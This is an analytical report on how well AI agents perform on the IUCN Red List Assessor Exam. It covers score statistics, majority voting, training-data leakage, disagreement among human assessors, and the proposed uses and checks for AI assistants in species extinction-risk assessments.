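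This calculation is cautious because it treats the five attempts as no more informative than one. If the model missed different questions at random each time, the 505 answers would be almost as informative as 505 separate questions, and the margin would shrink to 3.4 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two, depending on how often the model missed the same questions in different attempts.

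The majority-vote score of 87% is more clearly a pass. Its margin of error is about 6.6 points, so even the low end of the range, about 80%, is above the pass mark.

The simple formula works badly for scores close to 100%, where its range can go above 100%. Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives a range of about 90% to 98% for Claude Opus 5's mean accuracy and about 95% to almost 100% for its majority vote. The model is clearly well above the pass mark, but missing only one question out of 101 doesn't prove that it would get 99% on the next hundred.

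### What voting can fix

Voting helps when a model usually gets a question right but occasionally makes a mistake, such as misreading a number, because the correct answers outvote the wrong ones. If the model misunderstands the rule in the same way every time, voting won't correct the error.

The scores give some idea of which kind of mistake each model makes. Suppose a model had the same chance p of answering any question correctly, and each attempt was independent of the others. The chance of getting at least three correct answers out of five would be:

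p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances of exactly five, four and three correct answers. They add up to 95% when accuracy is 81%, and to 99.9% when it is 96%. The real figures could be slightly higher, because two correct answers can win the vote if the three wrong ones all differ.

Qwen3.8 Flash reached only 87%. If its mistakes had been independent, its majority-vote answers would have been wrong on about five questions, but they were wrong on 13. That would happen by chance about two times in a thousand, so some questions must have been much harder for the model than others, and it missed them repeatedly.

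The evidence is much weaker for Claude Opus 5, which missed one question. If its mistakes were independent, it would usually miss none, and it would miss one about 6% of the time.

Qwen3.8 Flash's mistakes were concentrated in a small share of the questions. It gave about 96 wrong answers out of 505. It lost the vote on 13 questions, and losing a vote took at least three wrong answers out of five, so these questions account for between 39 and 65 of the wrong answers. That means about an eighth of the questions produced between 40% and 68% of the mistakes.

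Claude Opus 5 gave about 20 wrong answers, at most five of them on the one question it still got wrong after voting. The rest were on questions it usually answered correctly, which is why voting removed nearly all of its mistakes.

A simple example shows how the local model's two scores fit together. Imagine that it answers 88 of the questions correctly 91% of the time and the other 13 correctly only 15% of the time. Its mean accuracy would be:

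(88 × 0.91 + 13 × 0.15) ÷ 101 = 81%

In a vote over five attempts, the agent would get nearly all of the 88 questions right and nearly all of the 13 wrong, scoring 87%. This combination matches both published figures, though others would too. It would also put the margin of error on the mean accuracy at about 5.6 points, and the bottom of the range at just over 75%.

In this example, running the model fifty times instead of five would hardly change the result. More votes would make the model's most common answer clearer, but that answer is wrong on 13 questions. So someone using such a model can't treat five matching answers as proof that they are correct.

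A question that a model keeps missing may also be a bad question. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes the selection of 82 difficult tasks for AI agents from 6,627 candidates, and reports that tasks no leading agent could solve were often broken. Some had instructions that didn't match the marking, and others had unclear conditions for success. Exam questions can have the same problems, especially if they ask for a judgement on which competent assessors could disagree.

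But bad questions can't explain most of the misses by the local model, Qwen3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 missed only one question by majority vote, so it gave the accepted answer to at least 12 of the 13 that Qwen3.8 Flash missed. The question that Claude Opus 5 missed is harder to interpret. Someone with access to the transcripts could check both the answer key and the model's reasoning.

### The chance of passing one exam

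Passing requires 19 correct answers out of 25. A candidate who averages above 75% can still fail on an unlucky set of questions. The table shows how often an agent would pass if it had the same chance of answering each question correctly.

| Agent | Accuracy | Chance of passing one exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet, without the guidelines | 59% | 6% |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 61% | 9% |
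| Claude Code, first trial | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, mean accuracy | 81% | 82% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet, second trial | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, majority vote | 87% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5, mean accuracy | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, majority vote | 99% | over 99.9% |

Near the pass mark, small differences in accuracy have a large effect on the chance of passing. An agent with exactly 75% accuracy would pass 56% of the time, while one with 90% accuracy would pass 99% of the time. The local model would fail almost one exam in five on a single attempt, but only about one in 25 with voting.

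Assuming that every question is equally hard makes little difference here. If the local model always got the same 82 of the 101 questions right and the other 19 wrong, and IUCN drew 25 of the 101 at random, the model would pass about 85% of the time instead of 82%.

On these figures, an agent that answers 80% of questions correctly should pass about four exams out of five, as happened in the first 2025 trial. Eight passes out of eight is less conclusive than it sounds, because an agent at 86% would do this about two times in three, and one still at 80% about one time in seven.

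Unlimited retakes make a pass even less informative. The local model would have a 97% chance of passing within two attempts, provided it got new questions each time. Even Claude Code with Haiku would pass after about 11 attempts on average. An agent's average score over many questions is therefore a much better guide to its ability than whether it has ever passed.

IUCN's trainers and Red List Unit staff, who check assessments, take a separate exam with a pass mark of 90%. If that exam also had 25 questions of similar difficulty, a candidate would need 23 correct answers to pass. Claude Opus 5 would pass about 92% of the time at its mean accuracy, while Qwen3.8 Flash would pass about 12% of the time on single attempts and 35% with voting.

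### Newer models

Claude Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. It was out by 25 July 2026, when Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny on how well it resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads). By 11 November, eight days after the preprint appeared, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 is also out, and it beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 2026).

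The exam has little room left to measure progress among the best agents. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 got only one of the 101 questions wrong, and about 20 of its 505 individual answers were wrong. A better model might average 98% or 99%, but with so few questions it would be hard to tell that improvement from luck.

The models still perform differently on harder tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents had to interpret an experiment on heat flow with the help of a simulator. The agents didn't know that the simulator sometimes left out part of the real physics. In those cases, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models handled the omissions only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models didn't handle them at all.

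The Red List exam can still measure more progress in models that people can run on their own computers, such as Qwen3.8 Flash. By majority vote, Qwen3.8 Flash misses 13 questions, at least 12 of which Claude Opus 5 has answered correctly.

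## Whether passing the exam shows that a model can assess a species

Weisz and colleagues call the exam "only a capability floor". A model that can't pass it probably shouldn't help with assessments, but one that passes may still be unable to carry one out. IUCN requires more than the exam from people, too. The student who ran the first trials earned the certificate but still couldn't contribute an assessment. According to *Can Claude Code pass the IUCN Red List Assessor Exam*, contributors must also be experts on the species or belong to one of IUCN's specialist groups.

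### What an exam question leaves out

An exam question about the invented lizard would supply all the numbers, so the candidate would only have to find the right rule and do the sums. In a real assessment, somebody has to find those numbers first.

The surveys might be in a thesis, in a forestry department's files or in a language the assessor can't read. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) cites research showing that 65% of the references in national biodiversity assessments are not in English, and that international reviews largely ignore them. Language models could help because they can read many languages, but only with documents that someone has made available. Some evidence isn't written down. A ranger may know that the lizards vanished from one valley after a fire, but an agent can't learn this unless someone asks the ranger.

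The assessor then has to decide how far to trust each source. If the 2014 team had surveyed in a cooler month, when lizards are less active, part of the 27% fall might not be real. An exam question could mention the weather as a clue, but in a survey report the dates might appear only in an appendix, and nobody would point out that they matter.

Mapping the range takes similar care. A distant record in a database may come from a misidentified animal, mistyped coordinates or a specimen collected in a forest that no longer exists. One such record can add thousands of square kilometres to the extent of occurrence.

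An assessment also depends on knowledge of the species. Suppose a specialist suspects that the lizards in two of the seven forest blocks are a separate species, and genetic tests confirm it. The original species would then have five locations instead of seven, which is few enough for Endangered under criterion B. An agent with no reason to doubt that the lizards were all one species could apply the rule correctly to seven locations and still get the category wrong.

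### What models remember about species

In August 2025, Uryu, a researcher at Tokushima University, tested how much of this knowledge models already have by asking five of them about 21,955 species that experts had assessed for the Red List in 2022 and 2023. Three of the models were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 3), and two were open-weight models run on local hardware (Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B).

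The models got little more than each species' name and had to answer from memory, without web search. Uryu left out models built to reason at length before they answer, because the study was about general knowledge. The first three scores below include partial credit.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose the species' taxonomic groups, from kingdom down to family | 94.9% |
| Pick out its threats from 12 broad types | 46.4% |
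| List the countries where it lives | 45.6% |
| Give its Red List category | 27.2% |

A program that gave every species the most common Red List category would have scored 32.2%. The five models' average was lower, although Uryu writes that they beat this baseline. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8%, but the other four averaged about 23%.

The models may have failed mostly because they didn't know the species, with confusion between categories a much smaller problem. Uryu thinks they failed mainly because they couldn't apply the numerical thresholds that separate the categories, citing how often they mixed up neighbouring ones. In 2,862 of the five models' combined answers, for example, a model called an Endangered species Vulnerable. Uryu puts those cases at 21.2% of all misclassifications, which implies about 13,500 in total. But the models got 72.8% of their 109,755 answers wrong, or about 80,000. The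 prompt told them to answer "null" if they couldn't determine a species' status, and such answers may account for much of the difference.

When the models were asked where species occur, only about 23% of the countries they named were correct on average, and about 5% of the answers included names that weren't on the approved list. Uryu cites an earlier study by Dorm and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble drawing accurate range maps and classifying threats.

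The figures on threats are harder to interpret. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers included at least one correct threat, but that on average only 4.2% of the threats named were correct. These can't both be true under one scoring rule. Every species in this task had at least one threat, so even a model that listed all 12 types every time would have at least 8.3% of them correct. Uryu's method allowed both strict and looser matching, and the two figures may have been scored differently, so it's unclear how badly the models did.

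The models did best on well-known animals. They gave the right category for 50.8% of mammals, 36.4% of birds, 33.5% of amphibians and 19.3% of plants. On distribution, they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. Uryu attributes the pattern mainly to how much people have written about each group. However, the models scored higher on distribution for amphibians than for mammals, perhaps because many amphibians have small, well-mapped ranges. The Red List's largest gaps are in plants, insects and fungi, so models seem to have learned least about the groups that most need new assessments.

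### Why the low scores don't contradict the exam results

Uryu's models had access to neither the facts about each species nor the rules, whereas the agents that took the exam had both, except in one trial in which the student removed the guidelines.

| Test | Facts about the species | Red List rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uryu's question on categories | from memory | from memory | 27% |
| Exam without guidelines (Sonnet, 2025) | in the question | from memory | 59% |
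| Exam with guidelines (Sonnet, 2025) | in the question | in files | 86% |
| A real assessment | the assessor has to find them | in files | not tested |

The questions also differed, so the table can't show exactly how much each kind of help mattered. But the rules alone would hardly have helped Uryu's models. The rule that a 50% reduction can make a species Endangered is of little use without information on how far a particular orchid has declined. The prompt also limited the output to a category code, so the models couldn't write out a calculation. A human expert given only a list of 21,955 names would probably do badly too.

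Uryu nevertheless concludes that the gap between models' performance on taxonomy and on conservation status suggests "inherent architectural constraints". On this view, today's language models are good at learning which words and ideas belong together but bad at reasoning with rules and thresholds, and more data won't fix that.

The exam is a fair test of this claim because candidates must apply those same rules. Uryu tested a Sonnet model in August 2025. By early December, a Sonnet model, possibly a newer version, was passing the exam with access to the guidelines, and Claude Opus 5 later averaged 96%. This suggests that Uryu's models were not held back by a permanent inability to apply thresholds.

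Uryu's paper also offers a more modest explanation, acknowledging that the simple prompts may have understated what the models could do and that the models did worst on the groups with the least written about them. Uryu further argues that people should keep the final say when evidence is thin or conflicting. That argument doesn't depend on the claim about architecture, and the exam scores don't refute it, because they don't show how an agent would handle two surveys that disagree.

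### Finding the facts in documents

Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, tested whether models could find facts instead of remembering them. The team used the Conservation Evidence database, in which researchers summarise studies of what works in conservation. They gave the models closed-book and open-book tests, tried six ways of retrieving documents, and compared the models with human experts on multiple-choice questions. Two members of the team, Sadiq Jaffer and Anil Madhavapeddy, later co-wrote the preprint on the Red List exam.

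The best systems did about as well as the experts at answering the questions and finding the right document. The method of retrieval made a large difference. Keyword search matches the exact words of the query, so it is good at finding a Latin name but can miss a passage about "logging" when the query is about "forest loss". Another method converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. It can find the passage about logging but may return one about the wrong species. Combining the two methods worked best. The researchers warned that general-purpose chatbots are likely to perform poorly without a carefully designed system around them.

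This is encouraging for Red List work, but the evidence is limited. People had already found, read and summarised the studies in the database, and each question had an answer in it. An assessor often doesn't know whether a useful survey exists. Older papers may use a name that taxonomists have since dropped, so a search under the current name can miss them. Imperial College London's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* also says that researchers still need to study more complex questions that require nuanced reasoning.

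Other researchers are trying to get models to extract data from the papers themselves. *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* describes a system for collecting reports of how species affect one another, with a preference for small open models that scientists can adapt and run locally. *Assessing the effectiveness of ontology-grounded AI term extraction using OntoGPT* (2026) tests a tool that matches the terms a model extracts to an agreed vocabulary maintained by experts. A similar tool could suit the Red List because IUCN has its own standard list of threats. It could record "timber harvest" in one paper and "logging" in another as the same threat.

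A tool that extracts a number correctly can still fail to judge how reliable it is. It could copy "29,200 adults" from the lizard survey but miss the sentence about the team skipping the steepest slopes.

### Answers a model may have seen before

A model tested on real assessments may have seen the answers during training, a problem called data leakage. A high score may then reflect memory instead of skill.

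Leakage of the exam answers into the agent's training data probably doesn't explain its 2025 results. Its average fell to 59% without the guidelines, which would be unlikely if it had memorised the answers. Leakage could still affect the results of newer models, although IUCN keeps the questions and answers confidential.

Published assessments are a bigger problem. IUCN puts the category, map and written reasoning online, and other websites copy them, so a model may have seen them in training. An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test by opening the species' page.

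Uryu's results give some idea of how much models have memorised. The species were assessed in 2022 and 2023, and the models' listed knowledge cutoffs ran from December 2023 to January 2025 (Grok 3 had none listed). Many of the answers must have been online before training ended, yet the models gave the right category only 27% of the time, so they clearly hadn't memorised most of the list. But they did much better on mammals than on plants, so leakage would probably inflate scores most for famous animals. Newer models may also have memorised more.

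The student who ran the first exam trials proposed testing models only on assessments published after their training data ended. IUCN's update of 3 December 2026 would work for testing Claude Opus 5, because the model was already in use by late July, so its original training data can't have included the new entries.

A split by date isn't enough, because most reassessments don't change the category. For the birds in the December update, a model that repeated each old category would have been right about 81% of the time, since only 79 of the 410 changed category. Testers should therefore report separate scores for species whose category changed and for those assessed for the first time.

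A year or more can pass between a workshop and the published assessment, and in that time someone may also mention the new category in a talk, a grant report or a news story. Testers would need to search for such mentions and drop any species affected.

### How often experts disagree

A model's score also needs a human score for comparison, and experts don't always put a species in the same category. In *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005) gave 18 assessors identical information on 13 species, which they classified under IUCN's system and two American ones. Under all three systems, the assessors' ratings for several species ranged from low risk to high risk. They tended to agree on species at the extremes of risk but agreed poorly on those in the middle.

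Disagreement in the middle of the range matters because the line between threatened and not threatened falls there. The study is more than twenty years old, and better guidelines and training may have improved agreement since. But it still shows that people given the same facts, as they are in an exam question, can reach different results.

Another experiment used species whose fate was already known. Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, assembled 18 pairs of birds and mammals, each with one extinct and one surviving species. Eight assessors rated them using information from before the extinctions. Individual assessors' ratings varied widely, but combining their judgements and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates improved the results. The ratings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in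 10–20%. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute much of the variation to assessors interpreting the same evidence differently.

Some of these differences come from vague rules. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* (Hayward et al., 2015) describes how assessors treat animals in fenced reserves. Under the guidelines, assessors count only wild populations and exclude any that would die out within ten years without intensive management. Some Australian authorities have left out animals in reserves fenced against introduced predators, while assessors in New Zealand have counted them. In Poland's Białowieża Forest, people feed the European bison in winter and cull them in summer, yet the Red List assessment included them.

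The same paper argues that some bias is deliberate. An assessor may hesitate to move a species to a lower threat category for fear of losing conservation funding. The paper gives examples but doesn't measure how common this is. A model doesn't depend on that funding, though it could still pick up a bias from the documents it reads.

When assessors have to find their own evidence, they can also disagree because their searches miss some of it. Clarke, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Options for reducing uncertainty in impact classification for alien species*, studied a separate IUCN system, which rates the harm that introduced species do to native wildlife. Two people independently assessed each of 100 insects from the scientific literature, and their agreement was fairly low. Incomplete searches were the most frequent cause of disagreement. In a second round, the researchers clarified the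 guidelines and let the assessors see each other's work, and agreement improved by 20% to 30%.

The team chose insects that were likely to have plenty of published evidence, so searches for obscure species could be even harder. An agent that searches more thoroughly than a busy volunteer might therefore improve consistency even if its judgement is no better. It could also make assessments worse by returning a long list of papers that looks complete but leaves out relevant ones.

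This limits what a model's score against published categories can show. Suppose two qualified assessors, working independently, agree on 70% of species. A model that matches the published category 70% of the time might then be about as reliable as either of them. If it matched 95%, the testers should first check whether it had already seen the published categories, because it would be predicting one group's judgement better than another expert could.

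### A trial of assessment itself

There is also no simple way to find out which category was right. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that researchers can't test the Red List just by waiting to see which species die out, since a threatened listing can prompt people to save the species. A good trial would therefore compare agents with several human assessors and examine their reasoning as well as their final categories.

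The organisers could start with 200 species from a Red List update published after the agents' training ended: 50 vertebrates, 50 plants, 50 invertebrates and 50 fungi. Each group should include both first assessments and reassessments, and enough of the reassessed species should have changed category to reveal an agent that only copies the old one. Three trained assessors who hadn't worked on a species would assess it independently, and each agent would assess it five times.

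The trial would need two rounds to separate judgement from searching. In the first, people and agents would get the same folder of evidence for each species, with surveys, location records and papers but no published assessment. Some folders should contain problems that assessors meet in practice, such as conflicting surveys or a misplaced record. In the second, everyone would start with only the species' name and a large library of documents that were available when the original assessors finished their work. The library would have to exclude the new assessment and anything that reported its result. Using different species or different people in each round would prevent anyone from relying on what they had learned in the first.

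If an agent did well with the folders and badly with the library, its main weakness would be finding evidence. Poor results in both rounds would suggest that it couldn't weigh evidence even when someone else had collected it.

The simplest measure would be how often each agent agrees with the human assessors, compared with how often the assessors agree with one another. If pairs of assessors chose the same category for 70% of species, and an agent matched an assessor's choice for 68%, the agent would be about as consistent with the assessors as they are with one another. With 200 species, the margin of error on a 70% agreement rate is about 6 percentage points. For a group of 50, such as plants or fungi, it is about 13 points, so the trial could detect only large differences between groups.

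Agreement on the category isn't enough, because an agent can reach the right category through an error. The lizard is Endangered under criterion A. An agent that failed to count locations would also call it Endangered, but under criterion B, which it meets only at the Vulnerable level. The organisers should also compare the underlying estimates, including generation length, population reduction, range and number of locations. Experienced reviewers could then mark the full drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and check whether the cited sources support the claims. They should record errors that put a species in too low a category separately from those that put it in too high a category, because the consequences differ.

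A smaller test could use simulated species, which have no published answers that could be in a model's training data. Akçakaya and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers simulated populations on a computer, applied the Red List criteria partway through, and checked which populations later died out. The organisers could generate survey results with gaps and errors from a similar simulation and give them to people and agents. Because the organisers would know the true population size and rate of decline, they could measure how far each estimate was off. This would test judgement about data but not the ability to search the literature. Keith and colleagues' pairs of real species would suit a language model less well, since its training data may include which of them are extinct.

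With three assessors for each of 200 species, the main trial would need 600 human assessments per round, and the people qualified to write them are already struggling with the backlog. The organisers could begin with 60 species, but the margin of error would then be about 12 points.

IUCN's own records could provide further evidence while taking less of the assessors' time. *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (2025) mentions a plan to ask IUCN for access to its database, with the full history of assessments. If the history includes drafts and reviewers' corrections, researchers could give an agent the unreviewed drafts and see which of the mistakes it catches. They would also need to count its false alarms, since an agent that objects to everything would catch every mistake.

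## Which steps of an assessment to give an assistant, and who checks its work

Weisz and colleagues suggest using AI assistants for "quality and consistency checks on draft assessments". The assessor would still gather the evidence and write the case, and an agent would look for mistakes before the draft went to review. AI could also help with most of the other steps, but its mistakes would be much harder to notice in some of them.

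| Step | What the assistant would produce | How a mistake would show | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing species to reassess | A ranked list | Some species near the top turn out not to have changed; changed species near the bottom go unnoticed | The specialist group, for the species it examines |
| Searching the literature | Documents and relevant passages | Irrelevant papers are obvious, missing ones aren't | A specialist who knows the literature |
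| Extracting data | Figures with their sources | The source gives another figure, or means something else by it | Anyone who opens the source |
| Mapping | A range map and measured areas | The range includes places where the species can't live | Someone who knows the region |
| Drafting text | The written rationale | A sentence claims more than the evidence supports | An assessor or reviewer who checks the sources |
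| Proposing criteria | A category and its code | The estimates don't meet the thresholds, or are themselves wrong | IUCN's calculator for the thresholds, experts for the estimates |
| Checking drafts | A list of possible problems | False alarms are visible, missed errors stay in the draft | The assessor, then the reviewer |
| Training assessors | Explanations and practice cases | An explanation contradicts the guidelines | A trainer, but probably not the trainee |

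### Choosing which species to reassess

Specialist groups can't reassess every species on schedule, so they have to decide which to do first. Starting with the oldest assessments can miss urgent cases. Cazalis and colleagues mention a pygmy chameleon from Mount Gorongosa that was Least Concern in 2014 and Endangered five years later, after rapid habitat loss.

Researchers have mostly predicted Red List categories with statistical models, which are much simpler than language models. They train a model on species that experts have already assessed to find how extinction risk relates to range size, nearby human activity, and traits such as body size. They then apply the model to other species.

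*One-fourth of IUCN Red List species assessments are out of date* (Neam, 2024) describes an index of this kind for amphibians. Neam, who works for the conservation organisation Re:wild, helped to develop the index with academic modellers. It predicts each species' category from its traits and from changes in climate and land use, then gives priority to species whose published category differs from the prediction. One was a frog from a single mountain chain in south-eastern Brazil, listed as Near Threatened. The team looked into the mismatch and found that someone had misapplied the criteria, and the frog is now listed as Endangered.

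There were also many false alarms. Neam reports that the index often rated a species as less threatened than its published category when experts on the species knew this was wrong. The index had no data on invasive species or disease, although a chytrid fungus is one of the main causes of amphibian decline. It could therefore underestimate the threat to a frog species that was dying of the fungus in an intact forest.

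Other models deal with species that have no useful category yet. Uryu cites Borgelt and colleagues (2022), who predicted that 56% of Data Deficient species may be threatened, about twice the share for the whole list. Nobody can publish an assessment based on such a prediction, but it can help researchers decide where to do fieldwork.

A predicted category doesn't help an assessor much, because the assessor has to justify it with criteria and estimates. *Modelling the probability of meeting IUCN Red List criteria to support reassessments* (Henry et al., 2024) therefore predicts which criteria a bird species is likely to meet. If the model predicts criterion A, for instance, a specialist knows to look for evidence of a steep decline.

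Cazalis and colleagues recommend that, besides overall accuracy, researchers report a model's sensitivity (the share of threatened species it classifies as threatened) and specificity (the share of other species it classifies as not threatened). Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity sorts 1,000 unassessed plants, of which 250 are threatened. It flags 200 of the threatened plants and 150 of the others as threatened. More than half of the flagged plants are threatened, so assessing them first is much better than choosing plants at random. But the 650 unflagged plants include 50 threatened ones. If assessors quickly listed all 650 as Least Concern, those 50 might not be reassessed for ten years.

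*Caution Needed When Predicting Species Threat Status for Conservation Prioritization*, a paper on plants, warns against hurrying to use machine-learned predictions to set global priorities. The Red List then covered only 9% of plant species. A model trained on those species could predict poorly for the rest if experts had tended to assess particular kinds of plants first.

Ranking species for reassessment still seems a fairly safe job for a model, because every species a group picks then gets a full assessment. The group could choose a tenth of its reassessments at random from the bottom of the list to find out how many changes the model misses. A language model might also fill some gaps in the data, for example by searching new papers for reports of disease.

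### Finding evidence and extracting it

In late 2025, the student who ran the first exam trials proposed using language models to search papers, unpublished reports and local field guides for facts about poorly known species. *Elevator Pitch AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments* (2025) suggests that AI could do in minutes a search that takes experts hundreds of hours. The best evidence for this hope so far is the test in which Iyer and colleagues' systems matched experts at finding facts in a curated database.

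Some of the same researchers are now building a system that works from the original papers. *plan-26-48* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes its three parts. Taposaur collects and indexes the full text of papers, Parsosaur identifies each paper's structure, and Synthesaurus helps experts refine the rules for which studies a review should include. Together they can turn a PDF into a screened study that a reader can trace back to its source. The team designed the system for evidence reviews in general, but an assessor needs much the same thing.

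Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and journals. This is hard to prevent when a model writes from memory, but fairly easy to catch when it works from a library of documents. If the assistant has to give the file, page and exact passage for every fact, an ordinary program can check that the file exists and contains the passage.

A real reference that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. A survey might report 29,200 lizards of all ages, and the assistant might enter that as the number of mature individuals. The program would find the number in the right file and pass it. Only someone who read the surrounding text and knew what IUCN means by a mature individual would see the problem.

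Checking the sources an assistant cites won't reveal the papers it missed. A specialist could test the search by listing ten important sources on a species beforehand and counting how many the assistant finds. If it finds only six, the group shouldn't rely on its searches for that kind of species. Even a score of ten would slightly overstate how well it searches, since the sources specialists know are probably easier to find.

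*Research Idea IUCN Red List AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments* proposes building a separate agent for each kind of information, such as population trends, habitat, trade and threats, and testing each agent separately. This seems better than relying on one overall score, because a group could use the habitat agent if it did well and still look up population trends by hand. The note also lists fieldwork and conversations with local people as things AI can't do.

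### Maps and measurements

Assessors can already automate much of the mapping without a language model. They can use sRedList, a free web platform that Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues launched in October 2023 and describe in *Accelerating and standardising IUCN Red List assessments with sRedList* (2024).

The assessor can start with the published range map, upload a new one or have sRedList build one. To do this, the platform gathers location records from earlier assessments, GBIF and a marine database. It filters out records that look unreliable, such as very old ones or records of land animals in the sea, and draws a range around the rest. The assessor can move or delete points and choose among several ways of drawing the boundary.

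sRedList then lists the countries in the range, calculates the extent of occurrence and suggests which habitats and elevations the species prefers. It compares these preferences with satellite maps of land cover to estimate the area of habitat, the part of the range where the species could live. Squares that contain records give a lower limit for the area of occupancy, and the area of habitat gives an upper limit. The platform can also estimate population size by multiplying the area of habitat by a typical density of animals, and past decline from changes in the habitat.

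This takes 5 to 15 minutes per species on average. Even at 15 minutes, running it for 18,000 reassessments a year would take 4,500 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Judging whether the results make sense would take longer.

The judging matters because a map can look neat and still be wrong. A satellite product might count the plantations replacing the invented lizard's habitat as tree cover, and the forest would then seem to recover while the lizards disappeared. Someone who had visited the site would notice, but a reviewer who saw only the final percentage might not. The sRedList team also acknowledges that the platform can't estimate declines from causes other than habitat loss, or how severe each threat is.

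A language model could help by running such a tool and explaining the settings, but there is little reason to let it draw the map itself. It could also look up rules for unusual cases. Under IUCN's guide to assessing amphibians, for example, a mapper with fewer than three location records for a species should draw its range from whatever is known about its habitat and ecology. If nothing is known, the mapper draws a circle of 10 km² (a radius of about 1.8 km) around each record. An assistant could apply that rule and remind the assessor to explain in the text that the circle reflects a lack of information.

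### Drafting text and proposing criteria

An assistant that drafts text could save assessors a lot of typing, especially in reassessments, where they start from a copy of the old text. But neither the exam nor Uryu's study tested whether a model can write a sound rationale. When updating an old assessment, an assistant may also reword an outdated claim so that it reads as if someone had just checked it.

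Proposing criteria is closer to what the exam tests. IUCN's calculator already applies the thresholds, so a language model could be more useful before that step, by explaining which estimates the calculator needs or suggesting a criterion the assessor hasn't considered.

Akçakaya and colleagues would like a tool that helps assessors choose the right pattern of decline, the choice that decided whether the lizard was Vulnerable or Endangered. A language model could set out the evidence for each pattern, but its ability to choose well between them is unknown. The exam is a poor test of that ability if its questions specify the pattern.

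An assessor who first sees the assistant's category, such as "Endangered", may look for reasons to agree with it. It would be safer for the assessor to enter estimates and a provisional category before the assistant shows its own.

### Checking a draft

An agent checking a draft assessment already has the facts and the rules, much as it does in an exam question, so the exam results are more relevant to checking than to any of the earlier steps. The student's research note also suggested using AI for a preliminary check that assessors had applied the criteria correctly and consistently.

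Suppose an assessor is updating the entry for an invented orchid that grows on limestone hills, and submits this listing:

**EN B2ab(iii)**

The draft gives an area of occupancy of 480 km², from 120 occupied squares. Quarrying is shrinking the habitat, and the numbers don't fluctuate much. The extent of occurrence is 21,000 km², too large for criterion B1. The database fields show eight locations, no severe fragmentation and 2,100 mature individuals, with no more than 240 in any subpopulation. There are no earlier counts. An agent that read the whole draft could return these queries:

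| In the draft | The problem | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The listing is Endangered under B2 | Endangered allows at most five locations unless the species is severely fragmented, and the draft gives eight | Is the number of locations right? |
| The rationale mentions "five known locations" | The database field says eight | Did this sentence come from the previous assessment? |
| The rationale doesn't discuss criterion C | The population and its largest subpopulation are both small enough for Endangered under C2a(i) | Is the number of mature individuals declining? |

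The agent can't settle the category from the draft alone. If there are five locations, the listing is correct and the assessor only has to fix the database field. If there are eight, the orchid qualifies only as Vulnerable under B2. It could still be Endangered under criterion C, but only if the assessor has grounds to infer that the number of mature plants is falling along with the habitat. The listing would then be EN C2a(i), which is the same category for a different reason.

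If the assessor used IUCN's calculator, it would detect the first problem, since eight locations don't meet the threshold, but not the old sentence in the rationale, because it uses only the estimates. A sensible checker would therefore use the calculator for the thresholds and a language model to compare the calculator's result with the text, references and map.

An agent could also compare drafts. Another assessor working on a second orchid from the same hills might treat all the quarries as one location, and each draft could look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one. Inconsistency between assessors is a known weakness of the Red List, so this could be one of the most useful checks.

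False alarms would limit how useful a checker is. Suppose it runs 20 checks on each draft and is as likely to get each one wrong as it was to miss an exam question. The chance of at least one false alarm on a sound draft would be:

1 − (accuracy)²⁰

At Claude Opus 5's mean accuracy of 96%, 56% of sound drafts would get at least one false alarm. Majority voting raises its accuracy to 99%, which would reduce that share to 18%. Even with voting, Qwen3.8 Flash would raise false alarms on 94% of sound drafts, with an average of between two and three per draft. Real checks could be easier or harder than exam questions, but small differences in accuracy matter more when an agent makes many checks per draft.

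Checking drafts is a good first task for an agent, as long as reviewers remain as careful as before. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the assessor's time, provided the agent cites the rule and the lines that seem to conflict. An error the agent misses would have been in the draft anyway, and the reviewer can still find it. An agent that drafts assessments, by contrast, can add new errors.

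The checker's main weakness is that it can confirm only that a draft is consistent. If the orchid survey missed half the plants, or the assessor overlooked a quarry permit, the category could be wrong even if all the numbers in the draft agree.

### Training new assessors

Training could be another early use. According to *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam*, Madhavapeddy pointed out that a tool like the exam agent could help people learn to assess species. It could create practice cases, show which rule a trainee had missed and explain it another way. It could also translate course materials, which would have helped the trainees in Guinea. Akçakaya and colleagues count language among the barriers to contributing, and want more investment in training assessors in the countries where the species live.

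A model that scores well on the exam may not teach well. It may give the right answer with a faulty explanation, and beginners are the least able to spot the fault. Trainers could avoid much of this risk by using cases with agreed solutions and having the assistant quote the relevant passage from the guidelines.

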